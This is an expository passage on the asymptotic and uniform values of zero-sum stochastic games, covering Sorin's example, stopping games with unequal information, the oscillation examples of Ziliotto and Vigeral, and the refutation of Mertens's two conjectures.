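In a match of unknown length, the lowest average payoff Player 2 can guarantee is 1/2. Let $f^*$ be the least upper bound, over all stages, of the probability that Player 2 chooses Left, calculated before the match and assuming that Player 1 continues. In table A, Player 1 waits for a stage where this probability is almost $f^*$ and stops there. In table B, Player 1 always continues and averages at least $1-f^*$ in the long run. The overall average is then at least about $\frac12f^*+\frac12(1-f^*)=\frac12$. Waiting would reduce Player 1's payoff in a match of known length,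 but the effect of any fixed delay becomes negligible as the match gets longer.

Player 1 can still guarantee 0.316 without knowing the length. In table A, Player 1 draws a threshold $z$ between $1/e$ and 1 with density $1/z$, and uses Big Match strategies designed to stop when Player 2's frequency of Left exceeds $z$. If Player 2 raises that frequency gradually to some level $u$, Player 1 expects $\frac12(u-1/e)$ from table A and $\frac12(1-u)$ from table B. The sum is $\frac12(1-1/e)\approx0.316$ for every $u$, and Sorin proves that Player 2 cannot do better by varying the frequency differently.

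### A stopping game with unequal information

The same problem can arise when nobody earns anything before play stops. In the following stopping game, a fair coin selects state A or B, and only Player 1 sees the result. Payoffs begin one stage after play stops.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 stops, alone or together with Player 2** | 1 | −1 |
| **Player 2 stops alone** | 2 | −1 |
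| **Nobody ever stops** | 0 | 0 |

Player 2 would like to stop in state B but not in state A. If Player 1 always stopped at once in state A, Player 2 could conclude that the state was B whenever the game continued, and stop.

When both players know the length $n$, the value is exactly $\frac{n-1}{4n}$. To secure it, Player 1 stops at the first stage with probability 1/2 in state A, and otherwise never stops. This alone gives an average of $\frac14\cdot\frac{n-1}{n}$. If Player 2 stops later, the expected payoff does not change, because $\frac14\cdot2-\frac12\cdot1=0$.

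Player 2's optimal strategy is to choose one of the $n$ stages uniformly at random and stop there. In state A, Player 1's expected payoff is then $(n-1)/n$ whichever stage Player 1 stops at, because waiting one more stage loses a stage of payoff but adds a chance that Player 2 stops alone first, and the two effects cancel exactly. In state B, Player 1's highest expected payoff is $-\frac{n-1}{2n}$. The average of the two is $\frac{n-1}{4n}$. With discounting, the value is $(1-\lambda)/4$, so the limit value is 1/4.

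Player 1's strategy does not depend on $n$, so it also secures nearly 1/4 when the length is unknown. But Player 2 can no longer hold the payoff to 1/4. Let $s$ be the probability that Player 2 would ever stop if Player 1 never did. In state A, Player 1 waits until Player 2 has almost no chance left of stopping, and then stops. This gives about $2s+(1-s)=1+s$ in the long run. In state B, Player 1 never stops and gets $-s$. The average over the two states is 1/2 for every $s$, so the game has no uniform value.

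Rosenberg and Vieille proved that the informed player can secure the limit value in every finite recursive game of this kind (cited in Ziliotto, 2013, *Zero-sum repeated games*). This class includes stopping games with constant payoffs.

### One player and infinitely many states

With infinitely many states, even a single player may have no good strategy for an unknown horizon. Suppose the player names a whole number $k$, then receives 1 for $k$ stages and 0 forever after. The state must include the number of payments remaining, so there are infinitely many states. If $n$ is known, the player can average 1 by naming any $k\ge n$. If λ is known, the player can get as close to 1 as desired by naming a large enough $k$. But every fixed strategy, even one that chooses $k$ at random, has a long-run average of 0.

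The limits of $v_n$ and $v_\lambda$ can also differ. Suppose the player chooses $k$ and receives 0 for $k$ stages, then 1 for $k$ stages, and then 0 forever. In an $n$-stage problem with $n$ even, the best choice is $k=n/2$, which gives 1/2. With discounting, the payoff is $(1-\lambda)^k-(1-\lambda)^{2k}$. This is at most 1/4, and for small $\lambda$ the player can get close to 1/4 by choosing $k$ so that $(1-\lambda)^k$ is near 1/2. So $v_n$ tends to 1/2 and $v_\lambda$ to 1/4.

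In both problems, the values do not converge uniformly over all states. In a state with $k$ payments of 1 remaining, $v_n=1$ up to $n=k$, although $v_n$ tends to 0 as $n$ grows. Renault recounts a 1992 theorem by Ehud Lehrer and Sorin that, in a one-player problem, $v_n$ converges uniformly over all states exactly when $v_\lambda$ does, and the limits are then equal.

Renault and Xavier Venel showed that a single player who may randomise has a uniform value if the states form a compact set, payoffs are continuous, and transitions are non-expansive. Non-expansive means that from two nearby states, the player can reach distributions over next states that are at least as close together. The first problem fails this last condition if we make its set of states compact by placing the state with $k$ payments left at the point $1/k$. The points 1/1000 and 1/2000 are close, but the corresponding states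 move apart as the payments run out.

According to Renault, every one-player problem with finitely many states, actions and signals has a uniform value, even if the player never sees the state. Hidden states alone therefore do not make the uniform value fail in these problems.

### How the discounted value can oscillate

In two-player games with infinitely many actions, $v_\lambda$ may have no limit even if there are only four states and both players see everything. In an example by Ziliotto, Player 1 decides how to leave state 0, where the payoff is 0, and Player 2 decides how to leave state 1, where the payoff is 1. The other two states are absorbing, with payoffs 0 and 1.

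In state 0, Player 1 chooses a number $x$. Play moves to state 1 with probability $x-x^2$, moves to the absorbing state that pays 0 with probability $x^2$, and otherwise stays in state 0. Player 1 therefore waits about $1/x$ stages to leave, and has a chance $x$ of leaving for the absorbing state. Player 2 faces the same trade-off in state 1, choosing $y$ and risking absorption in the state that pays 1.

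For small λ, a visit to state 0 uses up about

$$x+\frac{\lambda}{x}$$

of the remaining weight of the game, through absorption and through waiting. Player 1 wants to make this as small as possible, which means $x=\sqrt\lambda$ and a loss of $2\sqrt\lambda$. Player 2 has the corresponding loss $y+\lambda/y$. Since all the weight goes to payoffs of 0 or 1,

$$v_\lambda\approx\frac{y+\lambda/y}{(x+\lambda/x)+(y+\lambda/y)}.$$

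Ziliotto allows Player 2 to choose only 0 or a power of 1/4. If both players could choose any number, both would choose $\sqrt\lambda$ and the value would tend to 1/2. But when $\sqrt\lambda$ falls halfway between two powers of 1/4 on a logarithmic scale, Player 2's closest choices are $2\sqrt\lambda$ and $\sqrt\lambda/2$. Either choice carries a penalty of $2.5\sqrt\lambda$ instead of $2\sqrt\lambda$, so the value is close to $2.5/4.5=5/9$.

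| λ | $\sqrt\lambda$ | Player 2's best choices | $v_\lambda$ is close to |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{-20}$ | 1/1,024 | 1/1,024 | 1/2 |
| $2^{-22}$ | 1/2,048 | 1/1,024 or 1/4,096 | 5/9 |
| $2^{-24}$ | 1/4,096 | 1/4,096 | 1/2 |
| $2^{-26}$ | 1/8,192 | 1/4,096 or 1/16,384 | 5/9 |

The pattern repeats each time λ shrinks by a factor of 16, so $v_\lambda$ does not converge as λ tends to 0. This could not happen if Player 2 had only finitely many numbers to choose from, because Player 2 could not then make the risk on leaving arbitrarily small. By mixing 0 with a fixed number $y_0$, Player 2 can leave as slowly as desired, but the risk on leaving is always $y_0$.

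Vigeral (2013), in *A Zero-Sum Stochastic Game with Compact Action Sets and no Asymptotic Value*, had found an earlier example in which both players choose from an interval. Vigeral worked backwards, first writing down values that oscillate and then solving for transition probabilities that produce them. With payoffs of 1 and −1, the values from the two non-absorbing states are

$$\frac{\sin(\ln(-\ln\lambda))}{16}\pm\sqrt\lambda.$$

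The action labelled λ is optimal at discount rate λ. So as the players become more patient, their optimal actions change, and the ratio of the probability of moving to the probability of absorption keeps oscillating.

The oscillation is so slow that one full cycle starting at $\lambda = 1/100$ ends at about $\lambda = 10^{-1071}$. Vigeral chose a slow oscillation so that $v_n$ would diverge too. Neyman's comparison shows that the difference between $v_n$ and the discounted value at $\lambda = 1/n$ tends to 0 if $n$ times the change in the discounted value between $\lambda = 1/n$ and $\lambda = 1/(n+1)$ tends to 0. The slow oscillation meets this condition, although its rises and falls add up to infinity, so $v_n$ oscillates along with $v_\lambda$.

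### Mertens's two conjectures

Mertens proposed two general rules for repeated games with finitely many states, actions and signals. The first was that $v_n$ and $v_\lambda$ always converge to the same limit. The second was that if Player 1 observes everything Player 2 observes, Player 1 can secure this limit in long games, as in Sorin's example. Ziliotto refuted both with a seven-state game in which each player has two actions and two signals.

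In this game, the players take turns controlling play, and they see all actions and payoffs but not the exact state. Player 1 controls two states that pay 0, one safe and one unsafe, and can continue or quit. Quitting in the unsafe state leads to 0 forever, while quitting in the safe state moves play to the states that pay 1. After each decision to continue, both players see a signal that works like a fair coin toss. Heads halves the probability that the state is unsafe, and tails means it is certainly unsafe.

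If Player 1 quits after $n$ heads in a row, the risk is $2^{-n}$, and it takes about $2^{n+1}$ stages to get such a run. A smaller risk therefore requires a proportionally longer wait, as in the four-state game. Player 2 faces the same problem in the states that pay 1, but an extra state there makes the risk fall only after every second head, so Player 2 can take only the risks 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on. As a result, $v_\lambda$ again oscillates between 1/2 and 5/9. The game has finitely many states and actions, but the players can hold infinitely many beliefs about the state and can therefore choose among infinitely many levels of risk.

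The example also refutes the second conjecture, because the two players have the same information throughout. Other versions show that the signals are not essential. In one, the players see only past actions and produce the coin tosses by choosing simultaneously between two actions. In another, Player 2 knows the state and Player 1 does not.

Ziliotto also spaced the available risks further apart, so that Player 1 can use only powers of $2^{-r}$ and Player 2 only powers of $4^{-r}$. The discounted values then approach 1/2 along one sequence of discount rates and

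$$\frac{2^r+2^{-r}}{2^r+2^{-r}+2}$$

along another. For $r=10$ the second number is about 0.998. Ziliotto proved that $v_n$ also fails to converge when $r$ is large enough.

### Which convergence results remain

Renault reports a later theorem by Ziliotto that extends Lehrer and Sorin's equivalence to two players. If the sets of states and actions are compact and the payoffs and transitions are continuous, $v_n$ converges uniformly exactly when $v_\lambda$ does. The seven-state game meets these conditions if we treat the players' shared belief as the state. Similar beliefs have similar values, so if the values converge, they converge uniformly. So $v_n$ cannot converge in the original game either, even without the wider spacing.

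The limit value still exists in absorbing and recursive games with finitely many states, compact action sets and continuous payoffs and transitions. Vigeral asked whether it also exists in each of three other classes of games with compact action sets:

- games that we can describe with finitely many polynomial inequalities,
- games in which Player 1 has finitely many actions,
- games in which a single player controls each state.

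Ziliotto's four-state game shows that a game in the third class can fail to have a limit value. Its transition probabilities are polynomials, but finitely many polynomial inequalities cannot describe the set of all powers of 1/4. Jérôme Bolte, Stéphane Gaubert and Vigeral proved that a game in the first class has a limit value if it also belongs to one of the other two. Vigeral left open whether every game in the first class has a limit value, and whether every game in the second does.
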